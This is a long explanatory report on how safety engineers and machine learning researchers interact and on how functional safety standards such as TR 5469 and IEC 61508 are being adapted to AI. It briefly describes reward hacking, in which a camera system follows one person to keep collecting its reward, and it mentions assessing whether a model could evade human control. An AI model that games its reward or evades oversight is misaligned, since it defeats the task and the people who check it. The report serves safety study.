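Since 2018, researchers have surveyed vehicle engineers, counted papers and interviewed staff at technology companies, partly to find out how much safety engineers and AI researchers know about each other's work. The samples are small, and nobody seems to have measured how often the two groups work together.

### What vehicle engineers knew about machine learning

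The earliest detailed study, *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018), comes from Sweden. It combined a literature review, six workshops with people from the vehicle industry and an online survey. Volvo Cars and the truck maker AB Volvo were partners in the project.

Borg and colleagues began their review with 14 papers and followed citations in both directions until they had 64. Neural networks for flight control dominated the 29 papers from 2002 to 2007, and cars dominated the 25 from 2013 to 2016. Borg and colleagues thought carmakers could still learn a good deal from the aerospace work, so part of the gap they found was between two branches of safety engineering. They had also planned to classify the problems in these papers using the five that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016, such as reward hacking, but that list did not cover what the papers were about,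 so they had to devise seven categories of their own.

The survey ran in July and August 2017. Its 49 respondents worked in safety-critical industries, 20 of them on vehicles and 14 in aerospace. They rated their own knowledge of machine learning.

| Knowledge of machine learning | Respondents |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Basic awareness | 25 |
| Able to build it, alone or with guidance | 16 |
| Expert | 0 |

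Twenty-nine of the 49 people expected machine learning in safety-critical applications to become important to their organisations. Only 10 thought their organisations were well prepared to verify and validate it.

Carmakers may have had machine learning experts whom the survey missed, because the researchers aimed it at people in safety-critical work and found them through their own contacts and LinkedIn groups. Even if the sample had been random, finding no experts among 49 people would be consistent with up to about 6% of the profession being experts. Respondents who knew more about machine learning tended to attach more importance to the opacity of trained models. The correlation was 0.61, where 1 would mean that the two rankings agreed perfectly. Engineers who have never trained a network may therefore underestimate one of the main obstacles to assessing it, although 11 respondents did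 not rate opacity.

At the workshops, participants usually came to use "robustness" to mean "something you can trust", despite its technical definition. The organisers found it helpful to discuss a simple animal detector, which has only four possible outcomes: it detects an animal, misses one, raises a false alarm, or correctly reports nothing. Participants could then say that they wanted few missed animals and few false alarms, even in rain or sun glare.

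Borg and colleagues also contrast the "pioneering spirit" of deep learning with the conservatism of safety engineering, and write that impressive applications bring more fame than better engineering processes do. This is plausible, but it is their impression, and the survey did not test it.

### Counting papers on use and on safety

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada suspected that their colleagues were rushing to put machine learning into safety-critical systems without studying whether this was safe. To check, in *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) searched 16 conferences and journals from 2015 to 2020 for titles that combined a word such as "safety" or "risk" with a machine learning term. They found 140 relevant papers.

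| Subject of the paper | Safety publications | Software engineering publications | Machine learning publications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using machine learning in a safety-critical system | 14 | 4 | 23 |
| The safety of systems that contain machine learning | 15 | 7 | 19 |
| Using machine learning as a tool to analyse safety | 51 | 14 | 11 |

The rows add up to slightly more than the overall totals that Askarpour and colleagues report (38, 36 and 74) because a paper could count under more than one subject. On either set of figures, there were about as many papers on the safety of machine learning as on its use. The researchers had suspected that there would be fewer on its safety. They thought many papers on driving might not mention safety in their titles, so they also searched two conferences on intelligent vehicles and transport for machine learning terms alone. They found many papers on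 using machine learning, but in six years one conference had no papers on its safety and the other had only a couple. They concluded that their suspicion would have been correct before 2020 and was still correct for driving.

The driving result is striking but not quite comparable with the rest, because its search left out the safety words and so was bound to find more papers on use. The main count also has a problem with words, because two of its 140 papers are about "safe screening rules", which speed up a statistical calculation. "Safe" there means only that the shortcut never discards a variable that belongs in the answer.

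Askarpour and colleagues also conclude that machine learning researchers tend to ignore safety. Their table gives mixed support for this. It lists 19 papers on the subject in machine learning publications and 15 in safety publications, but 19 papers in six years is a tiny share of the machine learning field's output. NeurIPS, one of the machine learning conferences, accepted about 1,900 papers in 2020 alone. Counting papers by subject also cannot show whether people from the two fields wrote together or read each other's papers.

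### Showing hazard analysis to people who work on AI

Interviews give a better idea of what happens inside companies. For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering* (2022), Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic approached 37 people whose work had some connection with harm from AI systems, and eight agreed to talk. Four worked in industry, three were consultants and one taught software engineering for AI.

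All eight considered hazards important, but only one described a formal process that the company tracked. Several relied on spreadsheets. One company had paid bonuses to employees who reported a possible failure that later happened. Elsewhere, a team left its designer out of discussions about hazards "because he doesn't have AI in his title". A systems engineer complained that other engineers held back details from the safety team because they thought it was not "technical enough".

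Later that year, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022), in *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, interviewed 30 people at six companies about two methods from safety engineering. They explained failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) using the example of a car tyre, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) using the example of a new surgical technique. The interviewees then considered how each method might work on an AI system they had assessed.

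Most liked the structure that the methods would bring, since their own work had few fixed procedures. They also saw difficulties with FMEA. They thought it would be hard to divide a trained model into separate functions, doubted that they could list every way it might fail, and noticed that the method has no systematic place for how people interact with the system. In FMEA, an analyst also rates each failure from 1 to 10 for its severity, for how often it occurs and for how hard it is to detect, and multiplies the three:

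risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection

Such scores could be hard to assign. One interviewee, discussing existing practice, said that you don't know whether a social harm is 10% or 90% likely. If an analyst rates severity at 8 and detection at 5, an occurrence score of 1 gives a product of 40 and a score of 9 gives 360, so the same problem could rank near the bottom of the list or near the top.

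Interviewees also asked how either method could work on a large language model, which has no single application. A product manager thought the methods were "so far from where our engineering culture is at" that companies might need to hire a new type of person.

The interviewees had no expertise in safety engineering, and Rismani and colleagues spent only about five minutes explaining each method and ten discussing it. They acknowledge that the responses are first impressions. The interviewees also already worked on social and ethical risks, and only two were engineers. They were probably more open to hazard analysis than their colleagues who build the models, so the study may understate the distance between the two communities.

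### The National Academies' finding

The best-known statement about the separation is in an October 2025 report from the National Academies. The committee found that the machine learning and safety engineering communities have "different methods, standards, and cultures that must be reconciled", and called this its most important finding. It also reported "minimal interaction" between them.

These two statements have different support. The committee could point to the standards and to how developers train models as evidence for the differences in method. It notes, for example, that machine learning researchers tend to look for general solutions that work in many environments, and that only their data show which environments they have in mind. A safety engineer would want those environments written down at the start. The committee cites no survey or count to support the lack of interaction.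 Consensus reports draw on the information a committee gathers and on its members' deliberations, so this statement is an informed judgement by experts, and it does not specify how much interaction counts as "minimal".

The committee also concluded that using machine learning safely in physical systems requires a new engineering discipline that draws on both fields. Its terms of reference ruled out recommendations, which may be why it presented this conclusion as a finding. The report describes a precedent in the American research programmes on "cyber-physical systems", which from about 2000 combined computing with the engineering of physical equipment.

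### Newer studies and neighbouring divides

The differences remain even among people who work for the same company. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten engineers at a carmaker about data leakage, which happens when information from a test set gets into training. For example, if a camera records a pedestrian ten times a second and the team splits those images between the training and test sets, the detector will do well on the test partly because it has already seen that person.

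All ten participants gave similar basic definitions of leakage, but the machine learning engineers treated it as a question of how to divide the data, while the design and verification engineers connected it with whether the data represented enough driving situations. Both concerns are reasonable, and a team that attends to only one can still get a misleading score. The sample included only two design engineers and two verification engineers, however, so Babu and colleagues may have picked up differences between individuals rather than between roles.

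Some of this friction has little to do with safety. *Exploring CoCo Challenges in ML Engineering Teams* (2026) cites a 2022 study of 45 interviews at 28 organisations, in which data scientists and machine learning engineers often worked with different assumptions, priorities and terminology from their colleagues. If data scientists also struggle to communicate with programmers, we should not attribute all their difficulties with safety engineers to the history of safety standards.

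The best recent counts concern a different pair of fields, AI safety and AI ethics. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), researchers examined who had written 6,442 papers together, and found that more than 80% of collaborations stayed within one field. Such a figure needs a baseline. If a fraction *p* of researchers belong to one field and everyone chooses partners at random, the share of pairs within a field is

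p² + (1 − p)²

If two fields are equal in size, random choice would put 50% of links within the same field, so 80% would show strong separation. If one field has 90% of the researchers, random choice alone produces 82%. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) classifies how papers in each field treat the other field. About 95% did not engage with the other field at all, and only 163 papers did.

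Neither study covers safety engineering. Researchers could test the National Academies' statement fairly directly by applying the same methods to that field, perhaps by comparing authors at the safety conferences on McMaster's list with those at the machine learning conferences.

### Testimony from people who know both fields

A few people who have worked in both communities have described what they saw. They were giving personal testimony, and may have written it out of frustration.

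Francis Rhys Ward's *A tale of two research communities* (University of York, 2020) distinguishes safety engineers who work on autonomous systems from a newer group concerned with AI that might become smarter than people. Ward had worked on York's programme for assuring autonomous systems and was about to study how AI could learn human values. The post lists places where the older field was already studying AI, including a programme at DARPA and an institute at Johns Hopkins University, and argues that each group could use the other's knowledge. *Key Issues In Near-Term AI Safety Research*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, reports that AI safety researchers usually know the related work in computer science but are often unaware of safety engineering, a much larger and more established field.

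Safety experts can also lack experience with AI. *Stuart Russell on AI Safety* (2024), a message to a mailing list for system safety specialists, discusses the functional safety experts who were helping to write standards for AI. Its writer knew of one or perhaps two who had any experience with AI before they started, and compared this to explaining how to build a compiler without knowing how to parse a formal language.

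In 2026 a systems safety engineer who also campaigns about existential risk publicly asked why the profession was missing from AI safety. The engineer had spoken to some AI organisations and found serious doubts about whether the profession's methods applied. The engineer blamed both sides, saying that many safety engineers assume their methods will transfer with little change, or deny that advanced AI is a problem, while some AI safety researchers see that the methods don't transfer directly and then reject everything else safety engineers know.

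AI researchers at least know that system safety methods exist, so "missing" is too strong if taken literally. *Engineering a Safer World* (2026), based on a talk at that year's Technical AI Safety Conference, applies the ideas of Nancy Leveson, the safety engineer who developed STPA, to the risk of losing control of AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critical response to the *International AI Safety Report*, acknowledges that the report mentions system safety methods, though a mention is little evidence of whether anyone uses them.

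### Attempts to work together

*Functional Safety Of Artificial Intelligence For Machinery Applications* (ANSI B11.TR10, 2020), a technical report from the American machinery standards programme, gives guidance on communication between functional safety staff and data scientists. The safety staff know the machine's hazards, while the data scientists know what the AI can do but may know little about the machine. On a factory floor, for instance, the safety engineer knows that a press can crush a hand, and the data scientist knows that the camera system has trouble with dark gloves.

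McDermid and Jia (2020), in *Safety of Artificial Intelligence*, proposed a more detailed division of labour. Both communities held regular events on "AI safety", they wrote, but each event mostly attracted people from one side. Their model, which they call a sandwich, has three layers:

1. **System safety.** Safety engineers and experts in the application identify hazards and turn them into requirements for the model.
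2. **AI safety.** Machine learning specialists collect data, train the model to meet those requirements and provide evidence that it does.
3. **Software engineering.** Programmers apply established methods to the code, such as avoiding error-prone features of the language and using tools to check for mistakes.

They illustrate it with a model that recommends treatment for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had learned from hospital records when to give drugs that raise blood pressure. A sudden large change in the dose can disturb the heartbeat or send blood pressure too high or too low. Doctors made such changes for 2.6% of patients, but the model recommended them for 35%. A safety engineer would call the sudden change a hazard, and an AI researcher might say the model was not aligned with what its designers wanted. In the sandwich, the top layer sets a limit on how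 far the dose may change in one step, and the middle layer retrains the model to stay within it.

The example is good evidence that the two vocabularies can describe the same problem. It does not test whether separate teams of safety engineers and machine learning specialists would collaborate better if they used the model, and McDermid and Jia do not claim that it does.

Workshops and joint projects have continued since. Dobbe (2022) gave an invited talk on the systems perspective at the SafeAI 2022 workshop, and argued that people understand and experience safety differently. In Germany, the research association SafeTRANS published a roadmap, *Foundations for Safety and Explainability of AI Based Safety Critical Applications*, whose contributors included the head of a large AI research department. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*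 (2023) drew on interviews with ten people, including a functional safety manager, a data scientist and a developer of machine learning models.

Most training has taught machine learning to people who work on safety. The functional safety company exida offers a course on machine learning in safety-critical tasks. The engineering society SAE and the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS scheduled a two-day course, "Machine Learning for Safety Experts", in Munich in October 2024. Wevolver's *Mastering Machine Learning for Critical Applications* (2024) describes that course as a response to a skills gap. Courses that teach hazard analysis to machine learning specialists seem harder to find, although the interviews suggest that these specialists need training just as much.

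### Why the distance persists

Incentives are the explanation with the best evidence. In both sets of interviews from 2022, people said that companies had little reason to spend time on hazard analysis. Rismani and colleagues heard that research teams earn recognition for papers and product teams for launches, so a review that delays either is unwelcome. Martelaro and colleagues found formal hazard analysis mainly in regulated industries, such as aerospace, where companies have to do it. That comparison suggests that outside pressure changes what companies do, but it rests on eight interviews. Incentives also do more to explain why companies neglect hazard analysis than why university researchers in the two fields seldom meet.

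The speed of release is harder to separate from incentives. One of Martelaro's interviewees devised a new hazard analysis method and tried it at a company, which liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule. Another said that as soon as you finish reviewing a system, you have to start again because it has changed. These difficulties are real, but a company that valued the analysis more could allow more time for it.

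It is hard to tell how far a lack of training explains the distance between the two communities. The Swedish survey and the mailing list message suggest that many safety engineers knew little about machine learning, and Rismani's interviewees did not know safety engineering. But people who never meet another profession will know little about it, so this ignorance may be a result of the distance as well as a cause. The teacher whom Martelaro and colleagues interviewed covered fault trees in class but saw no sign that students used them afterwards.

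The evidence on liability is weak and mixed. Martelaro and colleagues report that wanting to avoid blame had discouraged organisations from looking for hazards. They also suspect that fear of liability led people to decline interviews. Two participants did ask to see the questions first, but busy people decline interviews for many reasons. One of Rismani's interviewees worried about being liable for a wrong decision made without guidance, which would be a reason to adopt an established method.

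The evidence of mutual scepticism consists of the case of the systems engineer whose colleagues held back details, the testimony, and the National Academies' remark that safety specialists are sceptical of AI models. Nobody has asked a large sample from each field what it thinks of the other. Some of the scepticism is reasonable. A safety engineer who cannot assess a pedestrian detector with the usual methods has good grounds to distrust it, and an AI researcher who hears that IEC 61508 advises against AI may fairly doubt that the standard was written with neural networks in mind.

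## How standards bodies reopened the question, 2022 to 2026

In January 2024 ISO and IEC published *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a joint report on AI in safety functions that engineers usually call TR 5469. It acknowledges that mature functional safety standards do not deal with AI and that some explicitly forbid it, which supports the doubt that the committee behind IEC 61508 had neural networks in mind. India adopted the same text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

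A technical report (TR) contains guidance but no requirements, so a company can follow TR 5469 but cannot claim to conform to it. Ladkin points out that courts and other outsiders pay little attention to this difference and treat any such document as a guide to good practice.

### Technology classes and usage levels

TR 5469 classifies AI by how well known methods can deal with the technology, and by what the technology does in the system. There are three technology classes:

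- **Class I.** Developers can build and review the technology using existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II.** Existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that make up the difference.
- **Class III.** Existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of adequate extra methods.

The class depends largely on the model's parameters. If engineers set them by hand, or can analyse and verify them after training, the model belongs in Class I. If the parameters are too complex for anyone to understand, as in most neural networks, the model belongs in Class II or III. One system can contain components of different classes. For example, a neural network may be in Class II while the code library that does its multiplications is in Class I.

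The usage levels run from AI inside the safety function to AI with no effect on it. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Where developers use the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The pedestrian detector in PED-1 |
| A2 | In a safety-related system, without making such decisions | A model that warns maintenance staff when valve Y may be sticking |
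| B1 | Only during development, where automated decisions are possible | A tool that generates part of the braking program |
| B2 | Only during development, without automated decisions | A tool that suggests test cases for engineers to choose from |
| C | Outside the safety function, but with an indirect effect on it | A driving model that keeps its distance from pavements, so that emergency braking is needed less often |
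| D | Outside the safety function and separated from it, so that it has no effect | A voice assistant that cannot reach the brakes |

Existing standards suffice for Class I at every level, and for every class at level D. For Class II at the other levels, developers need an "appropriate set of requirements", which they assemble from existing standards and extra methods. For Class III at those levels, TR 5469 identifies no adequate methods. At levels A1 to C, the scheme also allows only models that finish learning before use.

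### Classifying three systems

The pedestrian detector is at level A1, and its fixed parameters satisfy the restriction on learning. Its class is harder to settle. The developers would argue for Class II, citing their tests, their data checks and the car's monitoring. A sceptical assessor might answer that these methods are inadequate, which would put the detector in Class III. TR 5469 defines Class II by whether the extra methods achieve the "necessary risk reduction", so the team has to determine whether they do before it can classify the system.

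The right class also depends on the target. A team can feasibly test the limit in PED-1, so Class II seems defensible. For the same detector held to an airliner's limit, Class III would be more accurate. Yet neither side of the classification table includes the safety integrity level (SIL).

The second system checks a pressure sensor on a sealed vessel of gas. A program fits the formula P = bT to past readings, where P is the absolute pressure and T the temperature in kelvin, and warns maintenance staff if the sensor's reading strays too far from the estimate. The same formula follows from physics. If the vessel holds 2.0 bar at 300 kelvin, b should be about 0.0067 bar per kelvin, so engineers can reject a fitted value of 0.02. The system is Class I at level A2. If the plant's owners later used the estimate to open the relief valve, the system would move to level A1 but stay in Class I.

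The third is a large language model that recommends restaurants to the driver. If it had a safety role, it would be hard to argue for anything better than Class III. But it runs on a separate computer that has no connection to the brakes, so it is at level D, and its developers can use existing standards to show that the separation works. A later update that lets the assistant change the car's driving mode could move it to level C or A1, and the developers would have no accepted way to justify it.

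### Acceptance criteria for Class II

TR 5469 divides the work on technology that existing standards do not fully cover into three stages: collecting data, learning from them, and producing outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they want, find methods that address those properties, and set acceptance criteria. An overall argument must then connect the criteria to a general principle of acceptable risk, such as the British "as low as reasonably practicable".

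Suppose the team worries about low sun. For the data stage, it might require 10,000 training images with the sun less than 10 degrees above the horizon. For the learning stage, it might require that adding artificial glare changes fewer than 1 in 1,000 answers. For the output stage, it might require 600 independent low-sun emergencies without a missed pedestrian, the number needed to support a limit of 1 miss in 200. The 600 follows from the statistics of testing, but the figures for the other two stages are judgements. TR 5469 leaves developers to choose and defend such figures.

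The criteria also interact. In ordinary software, engineers usually design each protection so they can test it separately. But adding training images to improve the detector's response to glare may also change how it responds to umbrellas. TR 5469 lists this interaction and the lack of a specification written in advance among the main obstacles to verification.

An annex discusses how each technique in the tables of IEC 61508 part 3 applies to AI, and describes most of them as applicable. Coding rules apply to the libraries but are "very difficult" to apply to the model, and formal verification is hardly possible for a whole AI system. The annex is about Class I, so the detector's developers can rely on it only for the ordinary parts of their software.

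The annex also offers a partial workaround for the difficulty of specifying a pedestrian. Some industrial standards define person detection through measurable quantities, such as a given number of pixels or sensor readings within a tolerance, which engineers can trace to software functions. This works well beside a factory press, where the machine can stop for anything of roughly the right size, but a car that did the same on a road would also brake for cardboard boxes.

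### Terms from both fields

TR 5469 uses more of AI researchers' vocabulary than earlier safety standards did. It builds on ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 standard of AI terms, and gives two definitions of risk. One is the safety engineers' combination of probability and severity, which the rest of the document uses. The other, from general risk management, is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", under which a missed sales target is also a risk. The report also warns in a note that machine learning specialists use "validation" for a step in training, while safety engineers mean something quite different by it.

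TR 5469 includes reward hacking and safe exploration among its risk factors. Both were among the five problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016. TR 5469 describes a camera system that is rewarded for detecting people. The system follows one person around, collecting the reward continuously and missing what happens elsewhere. One suggested remedy is an independent system that checks whether the main one has earned its reward.

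TR 5469 also recommends applying a method from safety engineering, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), to the training process. Engineers might list a failure such as "labellers overlook people behind parked cars", its effect on the detector and a check that would reveal it. Khlaaf's objection that FMEA suits hardware is weaker here, because the engineers are analysing the steps people take and do not need a failure rate for the network.

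The term "data-driven" can still cause confusion. TR 5469 uses it for models created by machine learning. The 2025 draft of part 3 of IEC 61508 has an annex on "data driven systems", but this annex appears to concern ordinary software that engineers adapt by changing settings. Its headings refer to systems with more or fewer configurable parameters. An AI developer who searches the standard for "data driven" may start with the wrong annex.

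### Ladkin's objection from adaptive control

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 describes too narrowly how AI fits into a system. In a passage he quotes, a "model" contains knowledge about some subject, and an "algorithm" queries the model to produce a result such as a prediction. Ladkin compares the model to an oracle. This arrangement suits some theorem provers, which construct mathematical proofs by querying separate procedures for arithmetic and other subjects.

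The approach in the quoted passage does not suit adaptive control, as in NASA's modified F-15, where the network was part of the controller and its output affected the next sensor readings it received. The passage also treats the algorithm as ordinary software with no safety function of its own, but a wrong command from an adaptive controller can directly cause harm. Ladkin concludes that electrotechnical standards had not adequately addressed adaptive controllers and that TR 5469 did not change this.

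The published text answers part of the objection. It describes AI as a model plus its parameters. This differs from the wording Ladkin quotes, which suggests he worked from a draft. Under the published description, the formula for the F-15's correction is the model, and the network's weights are its parameters. A note also says that the three-stage diagram leaves out feedback loops in systems that change the situation around them.

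Acknowledging the loop does not give engineers a way to assess it. A controller's error affects its next input, whereas a pedestrian detector's error does not directly alter the scene in the next image. If each correction overshoots so that the error changes sign and grows by 10%, an error of 1 degree reaches nearly 7 degrees after 20 corrections. The first few errors would look harmless in a list of test results. The F-15's network also learned in flight, so TR 5469's restriction on learning would exclude it from level A1. Ladkin's conclusion about adaptive control therefore holds, even though the published description of AI fits the F-15 better than the description he criticised.

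He suggests that assessors ask whether a model gives accurate answers to the queries that could contribute to a hazard, and whether it can give reasons for those answers. A model that examines medical scans, for example, may be accurate even though "normal" has no exact definition. This would help assessors focus on the dangerous queries, but someone still has to decide how accurate the answers must be.

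### The third edition of IEC 61508

In February 2025, IEC sent national committees drafts of the third edition of IEC 61508. The draft of part 1, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2025), adopts the three classes and calls them "software technology classes". The standard would apply to Class I, and to Class II when combined with the additional requirements in ISO/IEC TS 22440. Class III appears only in a note, which allows engineers to apply SILs to the hardware that runs Class III software.

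Part 3, on software, is worded differently. It lists all three classes as software it covers, without making TS 22440 a condition. Read literally, this would extend the software requirements to technology for which nobody knows adequate methods, but it is probably a drafting slip. The two parts also give different clause numbers for the definitions of the classes, which suggests that the editors had not yet aligned the two texts.

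Voting on the final drafts of parts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7 closed on 13 November 2026. According to IEC's summaries of the drafts, the scope of part 1 includes a clarification on AI, and part 4 includes definitions of the three classes. IEC does not list AI among the main changes to part 3, so its summary does not show whether the odd wording on Class III has survived.

It also doesn't settle what has happened to the old advice against using AI for fault correction. TR 5469 reported in 2024 that the entry was under review. In the 2025 draft, the committee kept the old numbering of techniques and wrote "Not Used" wherever it had deleted one. The new edition may therefore contain the old rating, a revised one or "Not Used". IEC also lists no change concerning AI in part 7, which explains the technique. Voting had ended by mid-November, but IEC had not yet published the edition. The 61508 Association's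 *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date.

The new edition will contain few rules about AI. The committee limited requirements on AI to references to outside guidance, according to the foreword to the 2025 draft of part 3. Most of the rules for the pedestrian detector would have to come from TS 22440, which can contain requirements because it is a technical specification, unlike TR 5469. Its third part, with examples of application, was still at the committee stage when a comment period closed on 10 April 2026, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence*. If IEC publishes the third edition before TS 22440 is ready, developers of Class II software will be allowed to proceed under conditions that are not yet final.

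### Cars, aircraft and other sectors

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. It covers random hardware errors, systematic errors and "output insufficiencies", in which a component's output is not good enough for the situation, whether or not anyone calls that a fault. One example is a detector that misses people under umbrellas.

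Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers derive the AI component's safety requirements from the vehicle's. They then specify and check the data, analyse how training could go wrong, test the model and build a safety argument that they maintain once the cars are on the road. The document sets no general accuracy threshold. Its method resembles AMLAS, but a carmaker's suppliers are more likely to have to follow an ISO document than a university's guidance. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is provisional, and ISO must replace, convert or withdraw it within six years.

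In aviation, the American group SAE G-34 and the European group EUROCAE WG-114 have worked together since 2019 on a single process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, which was still in draft in 2025. The groups limited its first version to supervised learning, in which people supply the right answers for the training data, and to models that do not learn in flight. The draft treats a model and the software that prepares its inputs and handles its outputs as one unit with its own requirements. An assessor could trace a requirement to that unit and its data, but still not to individual parameters.

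The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published its own guidance, which it last expanded in March 2024. The guidance replaces the V of ordinary software development with a W. Developers train a model and verify it, then convert it for the aircraft's computer and verify it again. The second check is necessary because engineers often store the parameters less precisely to save memory and time. For example, if a pedestrian detector triggers braking when *p* reaches 0.5, rounding that lowers an estimate from 0.51 to 0.49 makes it miss a person the original model detected.

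EASA also sorts applications by how much authority they have, from assisting a person to acting without supervision. It asks developers to bound how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. In November 2025 the agency published its first formal regulatory proposal on AI and invited comments for three months.

Other sectors have added guidance to their existing standards. ISO's *Medical devices*, published in June 2026, explains how to apply the risk management standard for medical devices to machine learning. The draft amendment to the railway software standard, *Railway Applications*, covers AI tools that generate code, extract requirements or help with testing. It emphasises recording the versions of tools, models and data, especially when a tool runs in the cloud. A railway supplier may need to rebuild a program ten years later, by which time the company that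 ran the code generator may have replaced the model several times.

### Standards and European law

The EU's AI Act of 2024 makes technical standards more important for regulated products. It classes an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component of a product that EU law requires an outside body to assess, such as a lift or a medical device. The system's developer must then meet requirements on risk management, data, accuracy and human oversight. A company that follows officially recognised European standards is presumed to have met the requirements those standards cover.

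The EU AI Act leaves cars, trains and aircraft mainly to their own legislation, but EU institutions must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules under that legislation. The developers of a pedestrian detector for cars would therefore look first to vehicle regulations, while the maker of a similar detector for a factory machine would have to consider both the Act and the machinery rules.

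European committees were late with the standards for high-risk AI. In November 2025 the European Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed delaying the duties for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028 at the latest. The delay would give the committees more time to agree on a process, but they would still need evidence about which processes make a model safe enough.

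### Permission without an agreed threshold

The committees have made it easier to propose AI for a safety function. A developer can now cite documents that describe how to do it, and an assessor who objects can identify the class or stage where the argument fails. This improves on a single table row about fault correction. But two assessors could still put the same detector in different classes, and TR 5469 contains no test for resolving the disagreement.

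The draft third edition of IEC 61508 still allows a developer who meets all its requirements to consider the target failure rate achieved, even though IEC accepts that engineers cannot generally quantify the probability of systematic failures. Littlewood and Strigini criticised much the same reasoning in aviation, where at least a long record of safe operation supported it. Trained models have no comparable record, so following every requirement in IEC 61508 and TS 22440 would not by itself give a team much evidence of how often its detector misses pedestrians.

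If the team can test the target directly, as with PED-1, an assessor should probably require both the process and the test. The compromise is more troubling when the target is too strict to test.

The draft includes a note that developers can use a safety case to show conformance. This may help teams that have already written one under UL 4600 or AMLAS. But the safety case described in the note only has to show that the developers have met the standard's requirements, which is a narrower claim than that the system is acceptably safe.

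### Whether standards should be slow

IEC published the second edition of IEC 61508 in 2010, two years before AlexNet, and the third will probably follow in 2027. There is a reasonable case for this slow pace. Factories and railways keep equipment for decades, and assessors, suppliers and regulators all benefit from stable rules. A bad rule is also hard to remove once companies have built tools and won certificates based on it. If a committee had required 90% neuron coverage in 2018, developers might still have to meet a figure with no clear connection to safety.

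Evidence from use also takes time. To support a limit of one dangerous failure in ten million hours, a company needs about 30 million hours of driving without such a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driven for an hour a day, would take 82 years to drive that many hours. A fleet of 100,000 would take ten months, if nobody retrained the model in the meantime. A committee may wait for this evidence out of caution, but companies can collect it only by putting a great many cars on the road before the committee has finished.

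The main weakness of the case for waiting is that companies already sell cars with trained detectors, and without common guidance each decides for itself what is good enough. Slow committees also prolong the vicious circle in which nobody standardises a practice because nobody has enough experience of it.

The committees have kept the basic standard stable and put most of the material on AI into reports and specifications that they can revise more easily. This seems sensible, because if TS 22440 recommends a method that later proves useless, its committee can change the recommendation without reopening the rules for valves and relays. But the arrangement depends on readers knowing which documents are provisional, and Ladkin's remark about courts suggests that many will not.

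### Large models

These documents suit a pedestrian detector much better than a large language model. A detector has one task, a fixed set of parameters and a range of conditions that engineers can describe. The developers of a general-purpose model may not know what its users will ask. They also train it partly on unlabelled text and by reinforcement learning, and the draft aviation standard covers neither kind of training. Ladkin explicitly excludes such models from his analysis.

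A company can avoid the problem by keeping a language model at level D, away from anything that affects safety. Choosing a level is harder if managers at a chemical plant want a model to advise operators during an emergency. If an operator makes the final decision, the managers might argue that the model does not make decisions automatically and belongs at level A2. But an operator with 30 seconds to act may simply follow the advice, in which case the model would in practice be making the decision.

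TR 5469 warns that human supervision may not reduce risk enough and may add new risks. It gives the example of a driver who does not notice black ice, loses patience with the car's cautious driving and takes over. The usage level of an advisory model therefore depends partly on how people behave when they are tired, hurried or overconfident, which developers cannot learn by testing the model alone.

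## Developers of general-purpose models take up safety cases, 2023 to 2026

The chemical plant's managers, who want a language model to advise operators, at least know which vessels could burst and who will read the advice. The company that trained the model knows neither, because it may have sold the same model to a bank, a school and a software firm.

Safety engineers judge a system in its context of use, so they can assess little about a model that has none. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the American aviation regulator certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and assesses software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. They divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. In the first five, engineers describe the system's surroundings, state what the system should do, find the hazards, set safety requirements and check that these deal with the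 hazards. The developer of a general-purpose model can hardly begin these steps, because it does not know the model's surroundings. The next two steps, specifying how the system works and verifying it, are difficult for any trained model. This leaves very little to support the safety case, which is the eighth step.

Under ISO 26262, a supplier can develop a part before its use is settled, as a "safety element out of context". The supplier assumes a use, and the carmaker later checks the assumptions. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) describes applying this procedure to an electric motor. A car might have one motor per wheel, one on the rear axle and one for each front wheel, or motors only at the back. Covering every arrangement was harder than analysing one actual design. The problem is larger for a language model, which can be used in as many ways as its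 users can think of.

### Upstream and downstream safety

McDermid and colleagues use "downstream" for the safety of a system in its context of use, and "upstream" for work on a model's general capabilities. Their example of downstream safety is a humanoid robot. In a care home, engineers would limit how hard it touches frail residents. In a factory, the most important protection may be a way for maintenance staff to switch off its autonomy before they start work. An upstream assessor would examine a general-purpose model before anyone built it into a robot, and might ask whether it could evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

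Downstream and upstream safety work rely on different reasoning. Downstream engineers trace which faults could combine to cause a hazard. McDermid and colleagues know of no proposed theory underlying upstream safety, and suggest that it consists of repeatedly measuring a model's capabilities and then correcting the model.

Much upstream work uses capability thresholds. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework, for example, set "critical capability levels" for autonomy, biological weapons, cyberattacks and speeding up AI research. At these levels, a model may pose heightened risk unless the company adds protection. McDermid and colleagues argue that these thresholds are neither hazards nor failure modes, and look for closer equivalents to both.

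| AI developers' term | Nearest term in safety engineering |
|---|---|
| A dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon | A "particular risk", meaning one event with far-reaching effects, such as an aircraft engine that bursts and cuts fuel, power and hydraulic lines |
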